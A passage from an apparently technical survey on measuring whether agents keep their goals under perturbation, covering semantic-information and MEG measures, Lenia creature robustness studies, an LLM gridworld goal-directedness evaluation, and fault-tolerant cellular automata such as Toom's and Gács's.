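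A bird's information can have a high value, unlike a rock's or a hurricane's. Rocks swapped between fields are no more likely to crumble within a year than rocks left in place. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air will be much the same an hour later, even though it depends on a constant flow of energy. But a bird that has hidden food and remembers where will probably go hungry if it is moved to a strange forest.

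Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent in a row of five places, one of which contained food. The agent started in the middle knowing exactly where the food was, which is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. It could eat from one place away, so it didn't need to distinguish the three middle places. If it treats those three as the same, it has about 1.37 bits and survives just as well. These 1.37 bits are its semantic information, about 60% of what it knows. In a variant where the agent moved away from the food, the information had negative value because the agent would have been better off without it.

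Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the theory to a forager that roams a square field, burns fuel at a steady rate and turns towards food when it senses some. They measured viability by the forager's expected lifetime. They damaged its information by adding a random error to the direction it turned, and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. Lifetime barely changed until the noise reached a threshold, then dropped steeply. A forager that can sense food at distance $R$ and pick it up within distance $r$ begins to miss when the largest error in its heading exceeds $\sin^{-1}(r/R)$, which sets the threshold. If it senses ten times as far as it can reach, this is about 5.7 degrees. Changing the forager's speed or its way of searching did not change the threshold.

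*The Physics of Life*, a review by Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), reports similar thresholds in networks of coupled oscillators and in Daisyworld, a model of how living things regulate a planet's climate. An experimenter who tested only two or three mild noise levels would therefore have reported that the agent was robust, without learning how close it was to the threshold.

As a test of goal persistence, though, viability has the same weakness as the survival score. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a system could turn from one into the other without losing viability. The result also depends on $\tau$, as *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) stresses in applying the theory to medicine. The agent in the row of five places dies only after several steps without food, so if viability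 were measured before then, knowing where the food is would appear to have no value.

There is some disagreement about whether viability is the agent's own goal. Sowinski and colleagues describe it as coming from the system itself, unlike a utility function imposed from outside. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say, more cautiously, that the scientist chooses the viability function, and they defend the choice on the ground that continued existence is a precondition for almost any other goal. The cautious view is right, but there are exceptions to the precondition. An agent whose goal is to protect something else, like the guard of the heart described earlier, may do best by letting itself be destroyed by a glider.

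The scrambling method is still useful if the experimenter replaces viability with the probability of reaching the target set. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider a similar measure, the probability that a system is in a specified set of viable states. For example, a robot might bring home red items before a perturbation but not after it. Before the perturbation, scrambling what it knew about red items would have reduced how many it brought home. If scrambling what it knows about blue items now reduces how many of those it brings home, its goal has probably changed to blue. If scrambling makes no difference for items of any colour, the robot may be blind, broken or aimless, and it needs further testing.

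### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the agent's choices. It uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing a goal to a system is reasonable when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares a prediction of the agent's behaviour based on a supposed goal with one based on pure chance.

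They express the goal as a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a number. For a single decision, the goal-based prediction is that in situation $s$ the agent chooses action $d$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}$$

The number $\beta$ stands for competence. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best action becomes nearly certain. With $k$ possible actions, the score is

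$$\text{MEG}_U = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right]$$

where the average runs over the agent's actual choices, and for a series of decisions the terms add up.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 80%. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 \approx -0.50$, compared with $\log\frac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$ for chance, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

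A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative and the goal predicts avoidance as well as it predicts pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues accept this for simplicity, but mention that one could give negative scores to agents that do worse than chance. A persistence test needs this change, because otherwise a perturbation that turned a cheese-seeker into a cheese-avoider would not change the score.

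A better use of MEG is to calculate it for every candidate goal before and after the perturbation. If the cheese always lies under a lamp and the mouse always goes there, the mouse scores 0.69 for both cheese and light. In a probe that places the cheese and the lamp independently on random sides, a mouse that still follows the cheese scores 0.69 for cheese and 0 for light. If these scores are reversed after the perturbation but weren't before it, the mouse's goal has changed.

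MEG can also change when the agent's goal hasn't. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in CliffWorld, a four-by-ten gridworld where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. When they enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four, an optimal agent's score fell, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. Even in the same world, two almost identical agents can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different regions. So an experimenter who perturbs the world has to compare the agent's score with that of an undisturbed agent in the same altered world.

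A score of zero may mean either that the agent acts at random or that nothing it does makes any difference. Rajcic and Søgaard note that zero is the highest score any behaviour could get in their example of a grid without cheese. The same is true of their "cheese-craving stone", which can't move. Dividing each score by the highest possible score in that context would reveal such cases, because it would mean dividing zero by zero.

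Scoring is also harder in worlds that contain a second agent. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away from it, that mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Working out the best behaviour then requires modelling what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. This problem affects Core War, where the perturbation is often an opponent that responds to the warrior.

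Before applying MEG to patterns in Life, the experimenter has to choose which events count as decisions. For example, the direction of a glider's next move could be treated as its decision. The choice matters because every agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score if its own actions may count as its goal. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by calculating the score only for effects on the world.

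### Unable or uninclined

An agent that falls short after a perturbation may have lost the goal or the ability to reach it. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) designed a measure around this distinction in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They estimate a model's relevant capabilities separately, calculate how well it could do on a task that combines them if it used them fully, and compare this with how well it actually does. By this measure, most of the language models they tested were not fully goal-directed.

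The same comparison works in a toy world. Suppose a collision halves the speed of a gradient-climbing creature, and the number of runs in which it reaches the source before the deadline drops from 90 in 100 to 30. The experimenter can slow a healthy creature by the same amount. If the slowed creature also reaches the source in about 30 runs, the loss of speed explains the whole drop, and there is no reason to think the goal has changed. If it reaches the source in 80, the collision changed something besides speed.

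Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate gridworlds that it could see in full. Its moves got worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, which could reflect either a weaker goal or a harder task. To separate these explanations, the researchers altered the grids without changing their difficulty, by mirroring them, rotating them, flipping them along the diagonal, or swapping start and goal. None of their measures differed significantly between the altered grids and their originals.

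Arghal and colleagues also tested the model with a useless key. In the original version the model needed the key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. With the door removed and the key left in place, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. Someone who looked only at the success rate would hardly have noticed that the key still affected the model's behaviour.

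In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in an identical grid without the key. With about a hundred pairs of runs, a difference this small could easily be chance. The preference for the key seems more solid, but it needs checking against the grid without the key, because the model might favour that path anyway. Neither result shows that the model had adopted the key as a goal in place of the exit. The key looks more like a distraction that usually didn't stop the model from reaching the goal.

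Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including approximate positions for the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. An agent whose map is wrong may walk away from the goal while still trying to reach it, so a researcher who scores each move only against the true grid can mistake a false belief for a changed goal.

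### Controls

The undisturbed run needs the same start and deadline as the perturbed one and, in a world with randomness, the same random numbers. If the experimenter copies agents into a probe, the undisturbed agent needs to be copied too. Cutting a Lenia creature out of its grid may remove its faint outer edge, and any harm this does would otherwise look like an effect of the perturbation.

It is just as important to put something without a goal through the same test. For a forager, this could be one with a useless sensor. Sowinski and colleagues showed that such a forager lives on average for

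$$\frac{\text{starting fuel} / \text{fuel burned per unit of time}}{1 - v/v^*}$$

where $v$ is its speed and $v^*$ is the speed at which it would bump into enough food by chance to live for ever. At half that speed, it lives twice as long as its starting fuel would last. Suppose a forager with a working sensor moves equally fast and lives four times as long as its starting fuel would last. An experimenter who credited the sensor with all of the extra lifetime would be wrong about a third of it, because chance alone would have doubled the lifetime. For a block or an eater, a random clump with the same number of live cells would serve.

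Mutual information needs a baseline because estimates from few runs are too high. With four goals and five possible outcomes (the four goals and failure), the estimate from 100 runs will average roughly 0.09 bits even if the goal has no effect on the outcome. Recalculating the score after shuffling the goals among the runs shows how much of it is due to this error.

The experimenter should also choose the deadline, distance measure and target set using one batch of perturbations and report the score on another. These choices are easy to adjust after seeing the results, and changing only the window size raised the block's score from 22% to 99.7%. The test is harder if the second batch contains a different kind of perturbation, such as collisions instead of walls.

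Finally, small samples prove little. If an agent survives all of 10 randomly chosen perturbations, the 95% confidence interval for its true survival rate still reaches down to

$$0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.69$$

With 100 survivals in 100 trials, the lower limit is about 0.96, and raising it to 0.99 takes nearly 370 trials without a failure. Comparisons between agents are even weaker. Suppose one agent survives 10 of 10 trials and another survives 7 of 10. If they were equally robust, all three failures would fall on the same agent about one time in five, so the result is very weak evidence of a difference. In a toy world, the experimenter can make a more sensitive comparison by giving both agents exactly the same perturbations and looking at the cases where only one fails.

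These limits apply to samples. The block's 4 in 16 has no sampling error because it covers every flip in the window. In a deterministic world, repeating a run adds no information, and neither do runs that differ only in appearance. For example, a hundred gliders that start at different distances on the same path and hit an eater in the same way count as one trial.

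## Two perturbation experiments in Lenia

Lenia's cells take a continuous range of values, so experimenters can only test a sample of the possible perturbations. Two artificial-life studies have done this on a large scale. In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) searched for creatures that can get past obstacles. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) took four known creatures and hid parts of the grid from them. Both studies measured survival in detail, but it is less clear whether either measured a goal.

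### Searching for creatures that get past obstacles

Hamon and colleagues gave their Lenia world two layers. One holds the creature's matter and follows a rule that the search can change. The other holds obstacles and follows a fixed rule that removes any matter on top of them. This rule acts only at the obstacles, so a creature can detect an obstacle only by touching it and losing part of its body.

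The search adjusts 130 numbers in the creature's rule, along with the values in the 40-by-40 square of cells from which the creature grows. Each creature it finds therefore comes with its own physics. The study's preprint, *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024), describes the procedure in full. The program first tries 40 random parameter sets and records where the matter ends up after 50 steps. Then it repeats four operations:

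1. Choose a target position on the grid, usually a little beyond the positions reached so far.
2. Take from the record the parameter set that ended nearest the target, leaving out any whose matter nearly vanished or spread too far.
3. Improve this set by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each number would affect the error and moves all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces it. The error is the average squared difference between the grid after 50 steps and a small disc at the target.
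4. Run the improved set with 20 random arrangements of obstacles and record its average end position.

A pattern that reaches the target but spreads out still has a large error, because the disc is compact. In four of every five rounds, the program also randomly changes the parameter set before improving it, which adds variety.

The task gets harder during the search. Creatures start in the left half of the grid, which has no obstacles. The right half contains eight disc-shaped obstacles with a radius of ten cells, placed at random in each run. Each of the first eight targets lies about 15 cells beyond the previous one. Every run lasts 50 steps, so a creature must move faster to reach a more distant target, and eventually it must get past the obstacles too. Starting with distant targets rarely works, because the gradient provides little information unless the pattern already overlaps the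 target. When Hamon and colleagues chose targets uniformly across the grid instead, the search found 110 moving creatures, compared with 486 when the distance increased gradually.

### What counted as survival

A parameter set passes the first filter if its pattern meets three conditions over 2,000 steps. At the end, the pattern must still have some matter, but no more than about a tenth of what the grid could hold. Its average mass over the last 500 steps must be within roughly a factor of two of its average over the first 500. No piece of the pattern may be too far from the rest to affect it.

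The creature counts as moving if its centre gets more than 100 cells from its starting point within 1,000 steps. Hamon and colleagues then put each moving creature through 50 runs with 24 obstacles, one of them placed in its path. Its robustness is the share of runs in which it still passes the first filter, so the score is a sampled proxy for the size of its cognitive domain. They call a moving creature a sensorimotor agent if its robustness is at least 0.95.

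This threshold requires 48 survivals in 50 runs. A creature with a true survival rate of 90% would still pass about one time in nine.

More seriously for a persistence test, the filter never compares the survivor with the original creature. A creature that turned into a different compact pattern would count as having survived, and so would one that stopped permanently at the first obstacle, because the robustness score does not include the movement test.

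### More moving creatures, but no larger share of robust ones

Ten independent searches produced 1,600 parameter sets. Of these, 486 gave moving creatures, and 261 of those were robust. For comparison, Hamon and colleagues tried 117,000 random parameter sets, one for each simulated run in the ten searches. Only 30 gave moving creatures, and 20 of those were robust.

Most of the 1,600 sets took many simulated runs each to produce, so comparing 486 out of 1,600 with 30 out of 117,000 would be misleading. With the same number of runs, the search found about 16 times as many moving creatures as random trials did, and about 13 times as many robust ones.

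But the moving creatures from the search were no more likely to be robust than those from random trials (54% compared with 67%). Only 30 moving creatures came from random trials, so this difference could easily be chance. Those creatures may also have had an easier test, because a slower creature meets fewer obstacles in 2,000 steps. The ten best from random trials covered about 0.5 cells per step among obstacles, while the ten best from the search covered 1.9.

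The share of moving creatures that were robust, 54% overall, also varied widely among the ten searches. Two searches produced 183 of the 261 robust creatures, and nearly all of their moving creatures were robust. Without those two, the overall share falls to 26%. In five other searches, fewer than one in ten moving creatures were robust. Creatures from the same search are often related because the program builds new parameter sets from earlier ones, so the results amount to ten independent trials of the search method, not 486.

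However, training with obstacles does seem to help. When Hamon and colleagues removed the obstacles from training, the search found faster creatures, but they were far less robust, even compared with creatures of the same speed. The search is therefore useful mainly for finding many fast creatures, including some that can withstand collisions at speed.

### Forty-five further tests

Hamon and colleagues then tested the ten best creatures from each source under conditions that mostly differed from those in training. They varied nine things, each at five levels:

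- the number, size and speed of the obstacles
- how often cells update
- how many cells receive noise during the run, and how strong the noise is
- how much of the starting pattern receives noise, and how strong that noise is
- the creature's size

Each creature had ten runs per test. The table shows average survival rates for some of the tests. The last column is for the original Lenia papers' creatures, which people found partly by hand.

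| Perturbation | From the search | From random trials | Partly by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 motionless obstacles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Obstacles moving 1 cell per step | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Obstacles moving 2 cells per step | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Obstacles moving 3 cells per step | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Strongest noise in the starting pattern | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Creature shrunk to 15% of its size | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
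| Noise of standard deviation 1 in every update | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Strongest noise in every update | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

The search's ten best creatures averaged at least 0.90 in 38 of the 45 tests. That count is slightly inflated because the tests are not all different. One level of the update test leaves updating unchanged, with every cell updating exactly once per step. The standard arrangement of 24 obstacles appears twice, and so does noise of standard deviation 1 in every cell.

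The search's creatures fail when obstacles move fast or the updates are very noisy. All three groups survive motionless obstacles about equally well, but the search's creatures do much better against moving ones. Part of this advantage comes from selection, since the search's ten best were chosen from 261 robust creatures and the random trials' ten best from only 20. Across all 91 of the search's creatures that covered more than one cell per step among obstacles, the survival rate against obstacles moving two cells per step was 0.34, about half that of the search's ten best.

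With strong noise in the updates, the creatures found partly by hand do better than those from the search. The step size may explain some of this. It multiplies both the growth and the noise, so a creature simulated with smaller steps receives less noise at each step. Orbium's usual step size is 0.1, while the search allowed anything from 0.1 to 1. Comparing creatures with equal step sizes could test this explanation.

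The noise in these tests stops after 1,900 steps, which gives the creature 100 steps to recover before the final check. A score of 0.90 therefore doesn't mean the creature kept its form throughout the noise.

### Hiding part of the grid

Cool and colleagues used a different kind of obstacle. They marked regions of the grid as hidden and left them out of the neighbourhood average that determines each cell's growth. With $B = 1$ in hidden cells and $B = 0$ elsewhere, the average becomes

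$$U_t = \frac{K * \big(A_t \cdot (1-B)\big)}{K * (1-B)}$$

The numerator sums the visible cells with their usual weights, and the denominator is the total of those weights. Suppose 30% of the weight around an Orbium cell falls on hidden cells, and the visible ones contribute 0.105. Dividing by 0.7 gives 0.15, the average at which Orbium's cells grow fastest. If the hidden cells counted as empty, the average would be 0.105, and the cell would shrink at nearly the maximum rate. Using this formula amounts to assuming that the hidden cells resemble the visible ones.

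A creature responds to a hidden region before reaching it, as soon as the region comes within range of the kernel, whereas Hamon's obstacles have no effect until the creature touches them. This may explain why Orbium's robustness depends on the kind of perturbation. It often dies when it hits one of Hamon's obstacles, but it survived longest on average of the four creatures that Cool and colleagues tested.

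A Lenia cell's only input is the average that controls its growth, so withholding information from it also changes its physics. Cool and colleagues describe the creatures as blind to the hidden regions, but a creature near one is in effect following a different local rule.

### Recognising the same creature

To detect a creature that had turned into something else, Cool and colleagues needed a stricter test than Hamon's filter. They listed all the nonzero cell values on the grid from highest to lowest and called this list the profile. The distance between two profiles $a$ and $b$, padded with zeros or cut to the same length $m$, is

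$$d(a,b) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |a_i - b_i|$$

If one pattern has the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and another has 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the distance is $(0.1 + 0 + 0.2)/3 = 0.1$. Turning or moving a creature barely changes the distance, because the profile doesn't include the cells' positions.

A healthy creature's profile varies slightly as it moves. Cool and colleagues took 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed creature at different headings and calculated a typical profile from the medians. They set the limit of normal variation at the largest distance between this profile and any snapshot. A perturbed creature counts as recovered once its average distance from the typical profile over five consecutive steps falls below this limit, and as dead if its total mass falls below 0.01. Every other creature counts as not recovered, including those that explode across the grid or settle into another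 form.

The measure ignores shape. If an experimenter cut a creature in half and moved the halves apart, the distance at that moment would still be zero. Cool and colleagues acknowledge that different patterns can share a profile, but report that the measure reliably separates their creatures from empty grids, explosions and changed forms. It is good enough to tell whether a creature has recovered, though a measure that also compared shapes would be safer.

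### Three creatures turn away and one dies

Cool and colleagues built ten environments with hidden regions of different sizes, slopes and shapes. In each environment, they started each of the four creatures in the centre, facing each of 360 directions, and ran it for 2,000 steps. This gave 3,600 runs per creature.

Orbium travels straight until a hidden region comes within range, then turns away, more sharply as it gets closer. It copes best when it approaches at an angle. A second creature, K6s, tends to travel along the edge of a hidden region without turning away at once. K4s often follows an edge to its end and then leaves in a new direction. When K4s meets a hidden region head-on, it sometimes collapses into a pulsating shape, from which a K4s then emerges, travelling the opposite way. The fourth creature, S1s, dies on contact.

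Cool and colleagues call the turning agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown. Long paths alone would be weak evidence for it, because creatures that turn towards a hidden region may die early and leave only short paths. A second experiment gives better evidence. Cool and colleagues hid a three-by-three patch of cells at one point on a creature's body, left it in place, and recorded what happened. They repeated this for every nonzero cell of each creature. In all four creatures, a patch on one side usually caused a turn towards the other.

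The same experiment produced a map of where each creature is vulnerable. Orbium's deadly zone is a thin strip at the middle of its leading edge that widens towards the core. Patches in zones beside and ahead of this strip make the creature turn, in some places almost right round. K4s also has turning zones in front of its few deadly ones. Patches almost anywhere along the front of S1s kill it, so it has little chance to turn before it hits a fatal one. No single patch kills K6s, though some along its midline make it explode or change form. It turns less sharply than the others.

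Large turns happened only when the creature recovered slowly and its profile strayed far from normal on the way, but many slow recoveries ended with hardly any turn. The turning zones also lie next to the deadly ones. Cool and colleagues conclude that a creature's ability to steer is linked to its fragility, because the disturbances that turn it most also bring it close to destruction.

The creatures in these experiments may be turning in response to damage in general, rather than to a lack of information specifically. Hamon and colleagues got a similar response by erasing part of a creature on a grid without obstacles. The creature changed direction while it regrew the missing part, although every cell was visible. Putting obstacles or permanently empty cells in the same places as the hidden regions would help to separate the two explanations.

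### The same form on a new heading

Cool and colleagues explain the turns by what they call partial equifinality. Their creatures return to the same form after many different disturbances, but not to the same heading. Similarly, a ball knocked up the side of a circular gutter rolls back to the bottom, but perhaps at a different point on the circle.

A creature's heading is free to change because Lenia's rule treats all directions alike. The creature is equally stable whichever way it faces, so nothing pulls it back to its old course. (The square grid breaks this symmetry slightly.) S1s has the same freedom and still dies, so being free to turn isn't enough for survival. The disturbance must also make the creature start turning before the hidden region reaches a deadly zone.

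The attractor consists of the creature's normal form in all positions and headings. A mild disturbance leaves the creature deep inside the basin of attraction, and it recovers quickly on nearly the same course. A stronger one moves it close to the edge of the basin, where recovery takes longer and can end on a very different heading. A disturbance that pushes it over the edge kills it or turns it into something else. Cool and colleagues infer this from recovery times and distortions because they have no practical way to map the edge.

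The account explains how a creature can turn and survive, but not why it turns away from danger instead of towards it. Cool and colleagues treat the direction as a built-in property of each creature that could have been different. They also can't yet predict from a rule whether the creatures it produces will turn at all, and they tested only four creatures with one kind of perturbation.

Partial equifinality probably applies to Hamon's creatures too, since they also regain their form and leave on a new heading. In a persistence test, a changed heading alone is therefore poor evidence that a goal changed. It is also poor evidence that a goal persisted, because a creature without a goal would turn just as readily.

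### A target that exists only in training

Hamon's search selected creatures for being at a target position after 50 steps. The targets exist only in the training program. They aren't marked on the grid, and the creature's rule doesn't refer to them. Nothing makes a successful creature stop at its target, and in the tests it keeps travelling for up to 2,000 steps. A collision can send it off in a new direction. The tests measured whether it stayed intact, but not whether it got back on course.

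The goal "keep moving" fits these creatures better than "reach that position". Hamon and colleagues measure speed among obstacles, but they count it as zero in any run the creature doesn't survive. A low average can therefore mean that the creature usually died or that it usually survived and slowed down. To find out whether movement persisted, they would have to report survivors' speed separately.

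Hamon and colleagues require a sensorimotor agent to do more than survive. It must form and maintain its own body, and also show what they call behavioural functionality, meaning that it moves through a field of obstacles. A block in Life can't do this, but the robustness score doesn't measure such movement.

One of their informal experiments comes closer to testing a goal. They added a third kind of matter that attracts a creature, so that a person could lead it around the grid by moving a disc of this matter. The creature followed the disc and could still cope with obstacles and other creatures, though the added rule sometimes made creatures die or explode. When the experimenters removed the disc, the creature went back to its normal behaviour. The target set is easy to define here as the states in which the creature is at the disc. But a random search produced the candidate attraction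 rules and a person picked the ones that worked, so the experiment is a demonstration with no success rate.

### Persisting as a goal

Cool and colleagues suggest that a Lenia creature's goal may be to persist as a recognisable pattern that behaves consistently. They reject Heylighen's requirement that a goal-directed system be far from equilibrium, because it excludes any system without an obvious equivalent of energy, however rich its behaviour. They would prefer a continuous scale of goal-directedness, with a ball in a bowl near one end and people much further along. They think the complexity of a system's attractors might determine its place on that scale.

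This view has some merit. The creature returns to its form after many different disturbances, but by varying routes. Ashby's homeostat similarly abandoned old settings while keeping its magnets centred. An eater has no such freedom because it always restores itself in the same place. Three of the four Lenia creatures also turn in a direction that tends to keep them alive, and Orbium often does so before its body reaches the hidden region. An observer who assumed that Orbium aims to stay intact would predict many of its turns correctly.

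But the comparison with the homeostat is weaker than it looks. Because the rule is symmetric, the creature was never maintaining its heading, so it can't be said to sacrifice that heading to save its form.

A more basic problem is that survival can't be evidence that this goal persisted. If the goal is survival, every survivor pursues it by definition, so the persistence score is always 100%, even for a block that recovers from a flipped cell. No creature could survive with a changed goal or with its goal out of reach.

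The result also depends on what has to persist. A creature that turns into another compact, stable pattern has survived by Hamon's filter but has not recovered by Cool's measure. Its goal persisted if that goal was to remain some kind of stable pattern, but if it was to remain that particular kind of creature, the agent that had the goal no longer exists. K4s is harder to classify, because the pulsating shape gives rise to a normal K4s moving in the opposite direction. By Cool's measure this is a recovery once the profile is back to normal, but by Beer's strict standard it would probably be the end of one creature and the start of another.

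Both studies therefore measured survival, not whether a goal persisted. Calling survival a goal reasonably summarises a creature's behaviour and may help to predict what it will do next, but these experiments could not have shown that the description was wrong. An experimenter could test it by making the usual response fatal. A patch on Orbium's right side makes it turn left, so the experimenter could put such a patch on the right and a large hidden region close by on the left. If Orbium still turned left and died, this would suggest a fixed reaction that usually happens to keep it alive. If it went straight on, that would prove little, because the two reactions might have cancelled out.

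A better test would use a target outside the creature, such as Hamon's attractive disc. The experimenter could let a creature follow the disc, send the creature into an obstacle, and move the disc to one side once the creature had regained its form. An undisturbed copy would show how reliably a healthy creature follows the disc, and a run with the attraction switched off would show how often a creature reaches the disc by chance. A creature that regained its form but no longer followed the disc would count as having survived but lost its goal.

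## Keeping a goal under continual noise

Hamon and colleagues stopped the noise in their tests 100 steps before the final check, so the creatures had time to recover. An embedded agent may face noise that never stops and can flip any of its cells, including the ones that store its goal. It has to keep repairing damage faster than new damage arrives.

### One bit, three copies and a voter

Suppose an agent stores its goal as a single bit, with 1 for "go to the red lamp" and 0 for "go to the blue lamp". At every step, noise flips the bit with probability $p$. Let $r_n$ be the probability that the bit is right after $n$ steps. It is right one step later if it was right and didn't flip, or if it was wrong and did:

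$$r_{n+1} = (1-p)\,r_n + p\,(1-r_n), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_{n+1} - \tfrac12 = (1-2p)\left(r_n - \tfrac12\right)$$

The bit's advantage over a coin toss therefore shrinks by the factor $1-2p$ at every step. Since the bit starts out right,

$$r_n = \tfrac12\left[1 + (1-2p)^n\right]$$

With $p = 0.01$, the bit is right after 100 steps with probability $\frac12(1 + 0.98^{100}) \approx 0.57$. Even if the rest of the agent works perfectly, the agent then heads for the blue lamp instead of the red one about 43% of the time.

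Now suppose the agent keeps three copies, and after each round of noise a voter resets all three to the majority value. The stored goal changes only if at least two copies flip in the same step, which has probability

$$q = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.0003$$

Every vote leaves the three copies identical, so together they behave like a single bit that flips with probability $q$. The same formula, with $q$ in place of $p$, gives a probability of about 0.97 after 100 steps. The probability still declines towards one half, and extra copies only slow the decline.

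In an embedded agent, the voter is also made of noisy cells. If it outputs the wrong value 1% of the time and writes it into all three copies, the agent does slightly worse than with one unprotected bit. Giving each copy its own voter helps, because a single wrong vote then spoils only one copy, which the next vote can correct. Each copy goes wrong with probability $s \approx 0.0198$ per step, from either noise or a bad vote, and the majority changes with probability $3s^2 - 2s^3 \approx 0.0012$.

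| Probability that the goal is still right after | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three copies, perfect voter | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Five copies, perfect voter | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Three copies, one voter that errs 1% of the time | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three copies, three such voters | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Even the last row is optimistic, because it assumes a voter that errs at one step works again at the next. In Life, a voter would be a pattern, and a flipped cell often destroys a pattern permanently. If a voter has 100 cells and each flips with probability 0.01 at each step, the chance that none flips in ten steps is less than one in 20,000. The voter therefore needs something to repair it, and that repairer would also be made of noisy cells.

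### A law that takes the vote

One solution is to build majority voting into the world's laws, which noise can't damage. The mathematician Andrei Toom studied a two-dimensional automaton in which every cell is 0 or 1 and takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. The grid stores one bit as the value that nearly all its cells share.

The lopsided choice of neighbours is essential. If each cell instead took the majority state among itself and all four of its neighbours, a two-by-two square of wrong cells would last for ever without further noise, because each cell in it and two of that cell's neighbours would be wrong, making three out of five. Under Toom's rule, the square's north-eastern cell becomes correct in the first step because its northern and eastern neighbours are both correct. The two cells adjacent to it become correct in the second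 step, and the last cell in the third. A ten-by-ten square takes 19 steps. Meanwhile the damage can't spread outwards. For example, a correct cell just west of the square stays correct because its northern neighbour is also correct, even though its eastern neighbour is wrong.

Toom's theorem, published in 1980, concerns an infinite grid whose cells all start at the same value. If each cell goes wrong at each step with a probability $\varepsilon$ below some positive threshold, any given cell will still have the original value at any later time with probability close to 1. The errors don't have to be independent, as long as any $k$ particular errors happen together with probability at most $\varepsilon^k$. The noise may also favour one value over the other, since the condition limits only how often errors occur.

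The bit can last forever only on an infinite grid. On a finite grid, noise that can flip any cell will eventually flip most of them at once, though this takes far longer on a larger grid.

### Colonies that simulate cells

In one dimension, voting among neighbours doesn't work so well. A stretch of wrong cells has only two ends, and at each end the wrong side looks just like the correct side. According to the positive rates conjecture, no one-dimensional automaton whose cells interact over a limited distance could keep a memory under even slight noise. Peter Gács disproved this with an automaton so complicated that the full account, published in 2001, takes up more than 200 journal pages. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami, 2024) simulates part of a simpler version by Lawrence Gray.

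Gray's automaton divides the line into colonies of equal length. Each cell stores its address within its colony, its age on a repeating clock, and some other bits. A damaged cell can recover its address from its neighbours. For example, in a colony of ten cells with addresses 0 to 9, if the third neighbour to the right has address 1, the cell's own address should be 1 − 3 = −2, which wraps round to 8. The cell makes this calculation for five neighbours on one side and adopts an address if at least three of the five results match.

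When the damage is too large for this, a higher level can repair it. Each colony simulates a single cell, storing that cell's state as one bit in each of its own cells. Neighbouring colonies act as neighbouring cells of a simulated automaton, which corrects its own errors by the same method and passes the corrections down. The simulated cells form colonies that simulate larger cells, and so on without end. Each level repairs larger and rarer damage than the level below it.

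Gács's theorem, like Toom's, requires the probability of an error at each cell and step to be below some small positive threshold. If noise replaced every cell with random bits at every step, no information could pass from one step to the next, so Masumori and colleagues' description of the automaton as stable against any amount of noise overstates the result.

Their simulation included only the lowest level, with colonies of 271 cells and 293 bits per cell. The noise replaced a cell's entire contents with random bits, and they switched it off after 500 steps. With 5% of cells hit per step, neighbouring cells corrected almost every error in a single step. At 50%, damaged regions grew for a while, but the original state came back after the noise stopped, which did not happen at 60%.

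Recovery from 50% noise is surprisingly good for a majority vote, probably in part because damaged cells contain random addresses, which rarely agree with one another and so seldom outvote the correct ones. But 500 steps is less than 2% of the automaton's 34,688-step clock cycle, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the state would last under continual noise.

In some runs at 60% noise, the addresses returned in the right order but shifted along the line. If the colonies had been storing a goal, they would then have read it from the wrong cells. This would be survival without goal persistence, since the form recovered but the goal would not have.

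More computing power would not be enough to add the higher levels to Gray's version. Masumori and colleagues found that one of its rules for the simulation requires a cell to read another that may be well beyond its five neighbours on either side. They saw no easy way to fix this, though Gács's original design doesn't have the problem.

### A stored bit without an agent

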